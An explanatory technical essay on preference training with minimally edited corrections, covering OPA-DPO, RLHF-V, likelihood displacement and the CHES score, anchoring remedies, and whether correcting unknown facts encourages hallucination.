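An answer's length mostly determines whether it clears Yang and colleagues' probability threshold. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a correction that makes an answer a hundred times less likely has about the same effect as adding 21 tokens. A short answer with an outlandish correction could pass the threshold while a longer answer that the model sampled itself fails.

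A corrected answer is nearly the same length as its original and has the same words up to the first edit. The useful comparison is between the model's probabilities for the correct word and the false word after that shared text. By this measure, the Curie correction is on-policy, but the change to 1955 is not.

Yang and colleagues sample answers with two common restrictions. Each token must be among the 30 most probable, and among the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If 1951 has a probability of 0.90, a word with a probability of one in ten thousand is almost certainly excluded. Sampling therefore gives some texts zero probability, although the model itself never does. DPO uses the model's full probabilities, so it can still raise the word's probability until sampling starts to produce it.

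The model may also state a fact often but rarely in the editor's exact words. If the correction reads "a renowned cellist" but the model would normally write "famous for playing the cello", the probability of the first phrase understates how likely the model is to state the fact. A developer can avoid this by cutting off the answer just before the error, sampling a hundred continuations and counting how many state the fact correctly in any wording.

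An edit also changes the context for the words after it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the LLaVA-1.5-13B model describes a living room with a potted plant and, in the next sentence, a vase. GPT-4V changes the plant to a vase with flowers on the mantel, and the next sentence also has a vase with flowers. Each edit is small, but the corrected description introduces the same vase twice, which the model would probably not have done if it had written the first sentence correctly. GPT-4V also proposes a new sentence about Christmas decorations, because its prompt lets it add missing information where necessary.

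### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO starts from 4,800 image prompts in the dataset of RLAIF-V, a method that pairs answers sampled from the model. Yang and colleagues took the preferred answer in that dataset as a reference answer for each prompt. Their procedure then has four stages:

1. LLaVA-1.5 writes its own answer.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, this answer and the reference answer. It copies out each sentence, scores its accuracy from 1 to 4, classifies any error and rewrites false sentences with as few changes as possible.
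3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on both the corrected answers and the reference answers, for two passes over the data.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and also uses it as the frozen reference. Both the corrected and the reference answer serve as chosen answers against the model's original one.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the corrected answers, so they are closer to on-policy when DPO begins. It also makes the rejected answers less on-policy, because LLaVA wrote them before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model makes fewer errors and describes pictures differently. DPO therefore penalizes some errors that the model has already stopped making. Sampling new answers from the fine-tuned model and correcting those would keep both the rejected and corrected answers on-policy, but it would require a second round of editing.

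The DPO stage also weights each sentence according to GPT-4V's score. The stated purpose is to concentrate training on the errors and their corrections, as dense DPO does. But the published weights are highest for sentences with no hallucination (2.5) and lowest for completely false ones (1.0), so either the list of weights or the description must be wrong. The loss also includes a term that compares answers given the original image and a partly masked one, and a term that anchors the probability of the chosen answers.

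### What the log-probabilities and KL values show

To test whether DPO learns off-policy answers, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had significantly revised and computed each answer's average log-probability per token. Ordinary DPO barely changed the distribution of these averages, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly shifted it upward.

An average over the whole answer can barely change even when a correction succeeds. If training raises the probability of one corrected word in a 100-token answer from 0.0001 to 0.5, the average log-probability rises by only 0.085. Fine-tuning, however, raises the probability of all 100 tokens, including those GPT-4V left unchanged. These 200 answers had larger revisions than most, so the edits should affect the average more than in this example, but averaging only over the edited tokens would have been a much clearer test. The test also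 lacks a comparison with the model's own sampled answers, so it doesn't establish that the corrected answers were unusually improbable to begin with.

They measured KL divergence on the same 200 answers, by comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position and averaging.

| Models compared | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO alone, against the original | 0.039 | 0.044 |
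| After fine-tuning, against the original | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO, against the original | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO, against the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The full procedure moved the 7B model almost ten times as far from the original as DPO alone did. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary DPO can't move a model far enough to reach the corrected answers. But in the last row, DPO moved the fine-tuned model even less than it had moved the original one. If improbable chosen answers had been limiting DPO, it should have moved the model further once fine-tuning had made those answers likelier. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which peaked twenty times higher for fine-tuning (0.00002) than for DPO (0.000001).

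### The ablation

The strongest evidence comes from leaving out the fine-tuning step. The table gives results on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with labelled objects. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and coverage is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
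|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Adding the fine-tuning step to DPO roughly halves the hallucination rate in both models. The result is similar with half the training data. The 7B model's rate is then 15.1% with the step and 26.8% without it, and the 13B model's is 15.7% with the step and 25.6% without it.

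DPO alone also removed about a third of the 7B model's hallucinations, even though the corrected answers it trained on were supposedly impossible to learn. Its training pairs included the reference answers too, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

In the 7B model, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1. Together they lowered it by 23.1 points, slightly less than the sum, so two independent gains would explain the result even if fine-tuning didn't make the pairs any easier for DPO to learn from. The 13B model offers more support for the on-policy explanation. Fine-tuning alone lowered its rate by 10.4 points and DPO alone by 4.3, but together they lowered it by 19.0, so DPO lowered the rate twice as much after fine-tuning as without it. The relative reductions in the 7B model also seem to favor Yang and colleagues' explanation, since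 DPO removed 35% of the hallucinating descriptions without fine-tuning and 50% of those that remained after it.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of making answers on-policy from the effect of more supervised training. Fine-tuning gave the model complete, mostly accurate answers to imitate, and half of them were reference answers rather than edits of its own text. This training might reduce hallucination even if the later DPO stage used none of the same answers. One could test this by fine-tuning on accurate answers to other prompts and then running DPO on the same corrected pairs. If the benefit comes from raising the probability of the chosen answers, this version should do clearly worse.

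One piece of evidence for the on-policy explanation is that fine-tuning alone improved little with more data, whereas the full procedure kept improving. So the model was still learning something from DPO on the additional pairs that it did not learn from imitation.

DPO also lowered coverage in both models, with or without the fine-tuning step. In one published example, a young man sits on concrete steps looking at his phone. The 13B model still mentions the phone after fine-tuning, but after DPO it describes the steps, the sweatshirt and the backpack, but not the phone. So some of the gain comes from the models mentioning less.

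Fine-tuning results from RLHF-V suggest that minimal edits are closer to what a model can already do than answers written from scratch. When Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 image descriptions written by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its test answers with a hallucination rose by about 20 points to 75.3%, slightly above its level before any of their training. They explain that GPT-4V's descriptions contain details their model can't reliably see, so imitating them teaches it to make things up. In OPA-DPO, where half of the training answers were GPT-4V's edits of LLaVA's own descriptions, fine-tuning lowered the hallucination rate. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an edited answer keeps most of the original's level of detail.

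### The argument for single tokens

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. If this factor is bounded, an answer with a probability near zero stays near zero. They treat answers modified by GPT models as this improbable but don't measure their probability. The bound can also be very high. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is more than the 9,000 that 1955 needs to become as likely as 1951.

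The second part of their argument concerns a single training step at one position in the text. Let $h$ be the false token that the model favors, $z$ the token whose probability the step is meant to raise, and $c$ any other token that would be true. They claim that the step can't narrow the gap between the probabilities of $h$ and $c$, and conclude that a dominant hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training.

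Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.60, "some" 0.30 and "two" 0.10. A training step of size 0.1 on the scores toward "two" changes these to about 0.585, 0.302 and 0.113. The gap between "three" and "some" shrinks from 0.300 to 0.284, which contradicts the claim that it can't shrink. The proof correctly shows that $h$ ("three") loses at least as much probability as $c$ ("some"), but a sign error in its last line leads to the wrong conclusion about the gap. The weaker claim that "three" stays ahead of "some" does hold if the steps are small, however long the training continues.

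But the correction's target word is "two", not "some", and the claim excludes the target. In this example, "two" becomes as probable as "three" after about 14 steps and more probable after that. The proof also never assumes that the target is improbable, so it would apply equally to on-policy data and can't explain a difference between the two kinds. Finally, it analyses supervised training, which lowers the probability of other words only as a consequence of raising the target's. In a corrected pair, the rejected answer contains the false word at exactly this position, so DPO lowers its probability directly.

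### Choosing among the model's own answers

Because they argue for on-policy data, Yu, Xu and colleagues don't edit answers. They sample five answers per prompt and use a classifier to estimate the probability that each contains a hallucination. The classifier is a Qwen2-VL-7B model that also takes a reference answer as input. They fine-tuned it on 8,400 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, labeled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that used the reference answers and a list of the objects in each picture. On held-out answers, the classifier matched DeepSeek-V3's labels 90% of the time.

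The answer least likely to contain a hallucination becomes the chosen response, and the one most likely to contain one becomes the rejected response. If the classifier accepts all five answers or rejects all five, the researchers drop the prompt. This filter addresses a weakness of ordinary sampled pairs, where the better answer may still contain errors. But it also excludes prompts on which the model always fails, where corrections would help most.

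Training has two rounds. The first uses off-policy pairs, in which the reference answer is chosen and the model's hallucinated answer is rejected. The second uses pairs sampled from the updated model. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including versions of the second round with one change each. Object HalBench measures the share of descriptions that name an absent object, and on MMHal-Bench GPT-4 judges answers to 96 questions about images.

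| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 61% |
| Round one only | 48.7% | 50% |
| Round two, chosen answers from the model | 13.7% | 34% |
| Round two, reference answers as chosen | 24.3% | 48% |
| Round two, no prompts dropped | 19.0% | 65% |

With the same prompts and rejected answers, on-policy chosen answers did much better than reference answers, which is clean evidence that the source of the chosen answer matters. Off-policy chosen answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench in the second round, so the model did learn from them. Keeping all the prompts nearly doubled the data but made the results worse, and on MMHal-Bench the model hallucinated more than before training. Some chosen answers in that version contained hallucinations, which DPO then reinforced. A further refinement, giving more weight to pairs that the model can't yet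 tell apart, brought the final rates to 12.3% and 30%.

None of these versions used edited answers. The off-policy answers in this comparison were references that somebody else wrote from scratch, with their own style, length and choice of details. An edited answer shares all of those with the model's original, so it should fall somewhere between the two kinds tested. A fourth version of round two, in which an editor corrects the rejected answers, would show how close edited answers come to the sampled ones.

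### Which side of the pair matters more

A corrected pair has an on-policy rejected answer and a chosen answer that may or may not be on-policy, so it matters which side influences the result more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied the two sides separately. It ranked five answers to each prompt with a reward model and trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on different combinations. The table shows some of the average scores over three runs for prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The AlpacaEval scores are again length-corrected win rates, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

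| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Replacing the worst rejected answer with the second best lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 3 points, while replacing the best chosen answer with the second worst lowered it by almost 11. Keeping the chosen answers fixed and making the quality gap within the pairs two to three times as large raised the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A corrected pair necessarily has a small gap in general quality, and these results suggest that the small gap alone would do little harm. They also suggest that a correction can't make up for a poor original.

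The reward model measured general quality, so we can learn little from these experiments about what happens when the two answers differ in a single fact. The effect of on-policy data was also mixed. When Pan and colleagues took 10% of the data from the model's own rejected answers, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7 with good chosen answers and hardly changed with poor ones.

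They also explain why the rejected side can matter so little. When the chosen answers are fixed, the rejected ones are sampled from the current model, and $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is close to $\beta/2$ times the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers. The rejected part averages to zero over the model's own samples because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. This leaves roughly supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their test on UltraFeedback, fine-tuning scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and this form of DPO scored 37.6.

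Corrected pairs differ in one respect, because the developer keeps only the answers that contain an error. Let $E$ be the set of all such answers to a prompt. Averaging over the model's samples from $E$ gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid E)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(E)
$$

where $\pi_\theta(E)$ is the probability that the model writes any false answer at all. The rejected part no longer vanishes. At the first update it pushes directly against the model's total probability of making an error, with the most frequent errors counting the most. This holds only if the rejected answers come from the model in training. With another model's answers, DPO pushes hardest against the errors that the other model makes most often.

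### RLHF-V's corrections applied to another model

Yu, Yao and colleagues trained LLaVA, an older model than LLaVA-1.5, on corrections that annotators had made to the answers of another model, Muffin, rather than to LLaVA's own. The number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% in relative terms, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell by 5.9%. For Muffin, the full method had cut that share by 26%.

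We would expect this difference if correcting a model's own errors works better than correcting another model's. It also fits the earlier result that Llama 2 did worse after training on corrections of a smaller model's summaries. But several other things changed along with the model. Yu, Yao and colleagues don't specify whether LLaVA received the same fine-tuning on VQAv2 that Muffin did before DPO. If it didn't, the fairer comparison is the DPO stage alone, which cut Muffin's share by a relative 15%, still more than twice the effect on LLaVA.

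The chosen answers were also Muffin's, apart from the corrected words, so both sides of each pair were off-policy for LLaVA. The trial therefore can't show whether Muffin's errors or its chosen answers reduced the benefit. Yu, Yao and colleagues also applied their method to a stronger base model to build OmniLMM-12B. Only 4.5% of the objects it mentions in its descriptions are absent from the picture, but they give no figure for the model before this training.

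## When training makes the corrected answer less likely

As the Curie example showed, the DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

When the chosen answer loses probability, other texts gain it. This displacement is benign if those texts are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the Curie sentence, losing probability from "Physics" to "physics" is harmless, but losing it to "Literature" replaces one false sentence with another. Razin and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any displacement there does harm. The same is true of a birth year, which has only one correct value.

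### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model, in one word, whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the chosen word's average probability before DPO and at its largest drop.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
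|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

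When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the words that became more likely were variants of the chosen one, such as the same word with a space in front. When the two words meant nearly the same thing, words with the opposite meaning also became more likely. OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", almost stopped answering "No" and became much more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier work had attributed displacement to long answers, many training examples or small models, but here training on one pair of single-word answers was enough to cause it, even in a model with 8 billion parameters.

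### Why a third word can gain

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding $W$, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of their matching entries).

DPO changes both the unembeddings and $h$. Its changes to the unembeddings raise the score of the correct word $c$, lower that of the false word $f$ and leave all others alone. Its change to $h$ is in the direction $W_c - W_f$, which can change the score of every word. A third word's score rises if its unembedding points in that direction, whether or not the word is true. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word can't lose probability if $h$ stays fixed, so in this setting displacement comes from the movement of $h$.

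Rearranging their formula for single-word answers shows when to expect trouble. The log-probability of the correct word grows at a rate proportional to

$$
(1-p_c+p_f)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; p_f\,\|W_c-W_f\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{o} p_o\,\langle W_c-W_o,\; W_c-W_f\rangle
$$

where $p_c$, $p_f$ and $p_o$ are the current probabilities of the correct word, the false word and each other word $o$. Only the sum at the end can be negative. It becomes negative when the model favors words that lie beyond $c$ on the way from $f$ to $c$.

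As a simple invented example, suppose a model arranges birth years along a line from earlier to later, with 1951 at −1, 1955 at 0 and 1959 at +1. Training on a pair that corrects Yo-Yo Ma's birth year from 1951 to 1955 moves $h$ toward "later". The table shows the probabilities of the three years as $h$ moves, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the unembeddings held fixed.

| Stage | 1951 (false) | 1955 (true) | 1959 (false) | DPO loss |
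|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| Early | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.649 |
| Late | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.554 |

The true year gains probability at first and then loses it to 1959, while the loss falls throughout. The pair never mentions 1959, so nothing in it penalizes that year. In a real model, the changes to the unembeddings would favor 1955 and could delay or prevent this outcome.

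Corrected pairs have one advantage over the pairs in the one-word experiments. In those experiments, fine-tuning had already given the chosen words most of the probability, so little was left for the rejected word and the two helpful terms were small. In a corrected pair, the model wrote the false word itself, so $p_f$ is usually large. The formula then predicts that the correct word will become more likely at first, and that the risk of it becoming less likely will grow as the false word's probability falls.

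### The CHES score

For answers longer than one token, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$
\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{w,<k}), \quad H_l = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{l,<k})
$$

Here $h(x, y_{w,<k})$ is the embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen answer, after reading the prompt and all earlier tokens. $H_w$ is the sum of these embeddings for the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is the inner product of $H_w$ and $H_l$ minus the squared norm of $H_w$, and a higher score means the answers are more similar. The exact formula for displacement weights each inner product by a coefficient. CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1 because Razin and colleagues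 found that most are positive.

They tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback. For each model, they picked groups of 512 pairs at five score levels, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, except in the lowest group, where it rose.

Edit distance did not predict displacement. When the researchers grouped pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Pal and colleagues (2024) had found that pairs with small edits can cause displacement, but only in controlled experiments.

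### A model that learned to refuse less

Displacement was most harmful when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as better than other answers, using a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

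The researchers then tried two remedies. One added a supervised term to the loss, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, using a version of the score that averages the embeddings instead of summing them, so that it doesn't depend on length. Both prevented the fall, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the fall returned when they kept more than that.

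### What CHES gives for a corrected pair

The Curie answers have 17 tokens each, if every word counts as one. Their first seven words are the same, so the model predicts the first eight tokens, including "Physics" or "Chemistry", from identical text. The embeddings used for those eight predictions are the same in both answers, and only the nine for the suffix differ. CHES can also be written as $\langle H_w, H_l - H_w\rangle$, and for the Curie pair $H_l - H_w$ is the sum of nine differences, each probably small. Two identical answers score exactly zero, and the Curie pair should score close to that.

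Zero is a fairly high score. A pair's length-normalized score plus its score with the chosen and rejected answers swapped equals minus the squared distance between their average embeddings. The typical score is therefore negative unless chosen and rejected answers differ systematically in the size of their embeddings. For example, if the average embeddings all have length 1, two separately sampled answers whose averages have an inner product of 0.90 score −0.10, while the Curie pair, with an inner product of perhaps 0.999, scores −0.001. A filter that keeps only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs would probably discard nearly every corrected pair.

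But a CHES near zero doesn't prove that a corrected pair causes displacement. Two identical answers score zero, and training on them with DPO changes nothing because their gradients cancel. Every pair of one-word answers also scores zero, because both words follow the same text, yet the drops in the table of one-word experiments ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to $\langle g_w, g_w - g_l\rangle$ and the gap between the two answers in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. The gradients are probably similar in a corrected pair, so both changes are small, and the gap grows especially slowly because it depends on the square of the difference.

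Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, the difference has length 0.1 and their inner product is −0.05. The gap then grows by 0.01 while the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.05. If these rates held, the chosen answer would be about 150 times less likely once the gap had grown by 1. With an inner product of +0.05, it would be about 150 times more likely. So in theory a corrected answer's probability can move a lot in either direction, and the similarity of the two answers doesn't determine which.

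The type of edit also affects the unnormalized score. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of the two answers were positive, so the score tends to rise when the rejected answer is longer, as it is when an editor deletes claims. Hedging usually makes the chosen answer longer, which lowers the score.

All of this is inferred from a theory that covers a single moment of training and assumes DPO can adjust each hidden embedding freely. In the closest measurement on corrected pairs, by Yang, Luo and colleagues, DPO alone barely changed the average log-probability of 200 revised answers. This rules out a large fall across whole answers, but not a large fall at the edited word, which would hardly affect the average.

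### Corrections that work against each other

Training on other pairs in the dataset can also make a chosen answer less likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one training step on a single pair. The chosen answer and another answer similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took the step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities between answers.

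Their single-pair result doesn't necessarily contradict the one-word experiments, because it covers only one step, while Razin and colleagues recorded the largest drop over all of training. In the birth-year example, the true year also becomes more likely at first and less likely later.

Factual corrections can conflict even when all of them are right. Suppose a model also writes that Ernest Rutherford won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and an editor changes this to Chemistry, which is correct. The Rutherford pair favors "Chemistry" over "Physics", and the Curie pair favors the reverse. Razin and colleagues derive how much one pair affects another when answers are single tokens. With the probabilities assumed for Curie (0.30 for "Physics" and 0.60 for "Chemistry"), each pair's effect on "Physics" after Curie's name is a coefficient times an inner product of embeddings:

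- The Curie pair has a coefficient of $1 - 0.30 + 0.60 = +1.3$, which multiplies the inner product of the Curie embedding with itself.
- The Rutherford pair has a coefficient of $-1 + 0.30 - 0.60 = -1.3$, which multiplies the inner product of the Curie and Rutherford embeddings.

If the second inner product is 90% of the first and both pairs have the same weight in the gradient, the Rutherford pair cancels 90% of the direct push toward "Physics". The remaining 10% comes from the difference between the model's embeddings of Curie and Rutherford. Edits that teach a single rule, such as writing in capitals, don't conflict like this.

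### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The simplest protection is to add the supervised term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$, to the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that its strength $\alpha$ is hard to set. In its single-pair illustration, values of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's behavior essentially unchanged, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the model far from its reference. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised term pushes the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its push doesn't weaken as the model learns the pair.

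OPA-DPO, the method of Yang, Luo and colleagues, uses a gentler version, which they call an anchor. They had seen chosen answers lose probability during DPO and found that this hurt performance. The anchor adds the loss

$$
-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \delta\big)
$$

with $\delta = 0$, which compares the chosen answer with its own probability under the reference model. For a single pair, this doubles the initial push on the chosen answer and leaves the push on the rejected one unchanged. Unlike the supervised term, it weakens as the chosen answer becomes more likely.

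The table shows the results of leaving out the anchor and of leaving out the term that compares answers given the original image and a partly masked one. It gives how often descriptions of the 1,004 AMBER images contained a hallucination, and how often the model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence without ending its answer.

| Loss | Hallucination, 7B | Repetition, 7B | Hallucination, 13B | Repetition, 13B |
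|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.6% | 0.6% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| No anchor | 13.2% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| No image term | 15.4% | 15.7% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Neither | 16.2% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

Without the anchor, the 7B model got stuck repeating itself about eleven times as often, but its hallucination rate rose by only 1.6 points, and the 13B model's by 0.7. The anchor didn't prevent repetition by itself. Once the image term was removed, both models got stuck about equally often with and without the anchor. The experiment supports anchoring as a safeguard against degenerate text, but it provides little evidence about whether the anchor keeps true facts from losing probability to other false ones.

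In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead weaken the rejected side by multiplying $\Delta(y_l)$ in the DPO loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. They show that after one training step, the chosen answer's log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to $1 - f$, provided the gradients of the two answers point in broadly the same direction. That was the case for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs and should hold for nearly all corrected pairs, because the two answers share most of their text. The method also leaves a smaller gap between the answers, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat test, for models based on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B.

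For corrected pairs, $f$ may have to be very close to 1. When $f$ is below 1, the shared prefix no longer cancels, because the chosen answer raises it with weight 1 and the rejected answer lowers it with weight $f$. For example, a 100-token answer might have one edited word, with the model giving every other token a probability of 0.8. At $f = 0.9$, the shared tokens together receive a net upward push of about 2, if the model treats the text after the edit the same way in both answers. The correct word gets a push of +1 and the false word gets −0.9, so about half of the training signal would go to words the editor didn't change.

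Cho and colleagues trace the problem to the rejected answer's influence on the loss. DPO depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so driving the rejected one to zero minimizes the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. The closer it gets to zero, the more strongly the loss responds to further reductions. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

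$$
\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)
$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss only so far. Suppose the answers are single words, with the chosen answer "Physics" at 0.30, the rejected answer "Chemistry" at 0.60, and $\lambda = 0.5$. Even if the probability of "Chemistry" falls to zero, the mixture falls only to 0.30. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss then can't go below 0.659 unless training raises the probability of "Physics". Cho and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair whose loss never rises during training, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, so "Physics" could not fall below 0.15.

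In a long corrected answer, all of these remedies also make the shared text more likely, because they reward raising the chosen answer's own probability, not only its lead over the rejected one. Like SALT, they reinforce any error the editor missed, so a strong anchor could reduce accuracy considerably. Applying the anchor only to the edited words, which the editor's record already marks, would avoid this.

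### Are small differences good or bad?

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with sufficiently distinct answers, while Huang and Goyal's results with DCRM favor pairs that differ little except in quality. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In the refusal experiment, most pairs consisted of two refusals, and breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the difference between the answers taught the model nothing about refusing. The answers in a well-corrected pair also differ only slightly, but the model should learn that difference.

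The geometry doesn't depend on whether a difference is meaningful, though. A false word and its correction are usually the same kind of word, such as two years or two sciences, so their unembeddings are probably similar, like those of "No" and "Never". In the image studies, DPO on corrected pairs still lowered hallucination rates in several models. But those models had the picture to draw on, which should help them prefer the right answer to a third, false one, and a model writing a biography from memory has no such source.

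A developer can check for displacement during training by recording the probabilities of the correct and the false word after the text that precedes both. If the false word loses probability and the correct one doesn't gain, the lost probability is going to other words. Sampling a few dozen continuations from the same point would show whether those words are other ways of stating the right fact or new errors.

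## Corrections that state facts the model does not know

A wrong count in a caption contradicts the image, and correcting it trains a skill that the model can use on other images. A false birth year in a closed-book biography is an error of memory.

A model sometimes makes a factual error even though it has learned the correct fact. In the Curie example, the model gives "Physics" a probability of 0.30 and already assigns the true sentence twice the probability of the false one. Training only has to make the correct answer more likely.

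Others are guesses. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and adding that specific details were not readily available. It then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law. Wildes, born in 1933, defended John Lennon against deportation. Suppose a model writes this:

> Leon Wildes is an American immigration lawyer, born in 1941.

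Suppose a model writes 1941 where the correct year is 1933, and that it would have given any of 20 years, including 1933, with a probability of 0.05 each. An editor who changes 1941 to 1933 makes the sentence true, but the model had no more reason to write 1933 than any of the other years.

### The argument, step by step

The case against such corrections has four steps:

1. The model can't recall when Wildes was born. Asked several times, it gives different years.
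2. Training makes the sentence with his birth year more likely anyway.
3. To the model, Wildes resembles other little-known people, so it also becomes more likely to state birth years for them.
4. It doesn't know those years either, so most of the ones it states are false.

Researchers developed this argument for supervised fine-tuning, where the loss rewards every word of the target, including "born in". In DPO on a corrected pair, the words "born in" come before the edit and cancel, and both answers give a year, so the pair neither rewards nor penalizes giving one. This makes the third step much weaker for plain DPO. It is strong again with any method that also raises the chosen answer's own probability, such as SALT, an anchor or a round of fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO.

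DPO on corrected pairs also lowers the probability of the false claim, which supervised training doesn't do directly, but this helps with slips more than with guesses. Suppose training moves the scores of the true and the false word by equal and opposite amounts until the odds of the true word over the false one are 100 times higher. "Physics" then has a probability of 0.95, because the model had only one serious alternative. The probability of 1933 rises only to 0.36. The probability of 1941 falls almost to zero, but the other 18 years share 0.64, so the model still gives a false year nearly two times out of three. It also still gives a year for everyone else it knows nothing about.

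### Experiments with unknown facts

Later work builds on an experiment in Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions about people, places and works. Before training, they asked the model each question with 10 different sets of example questions. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

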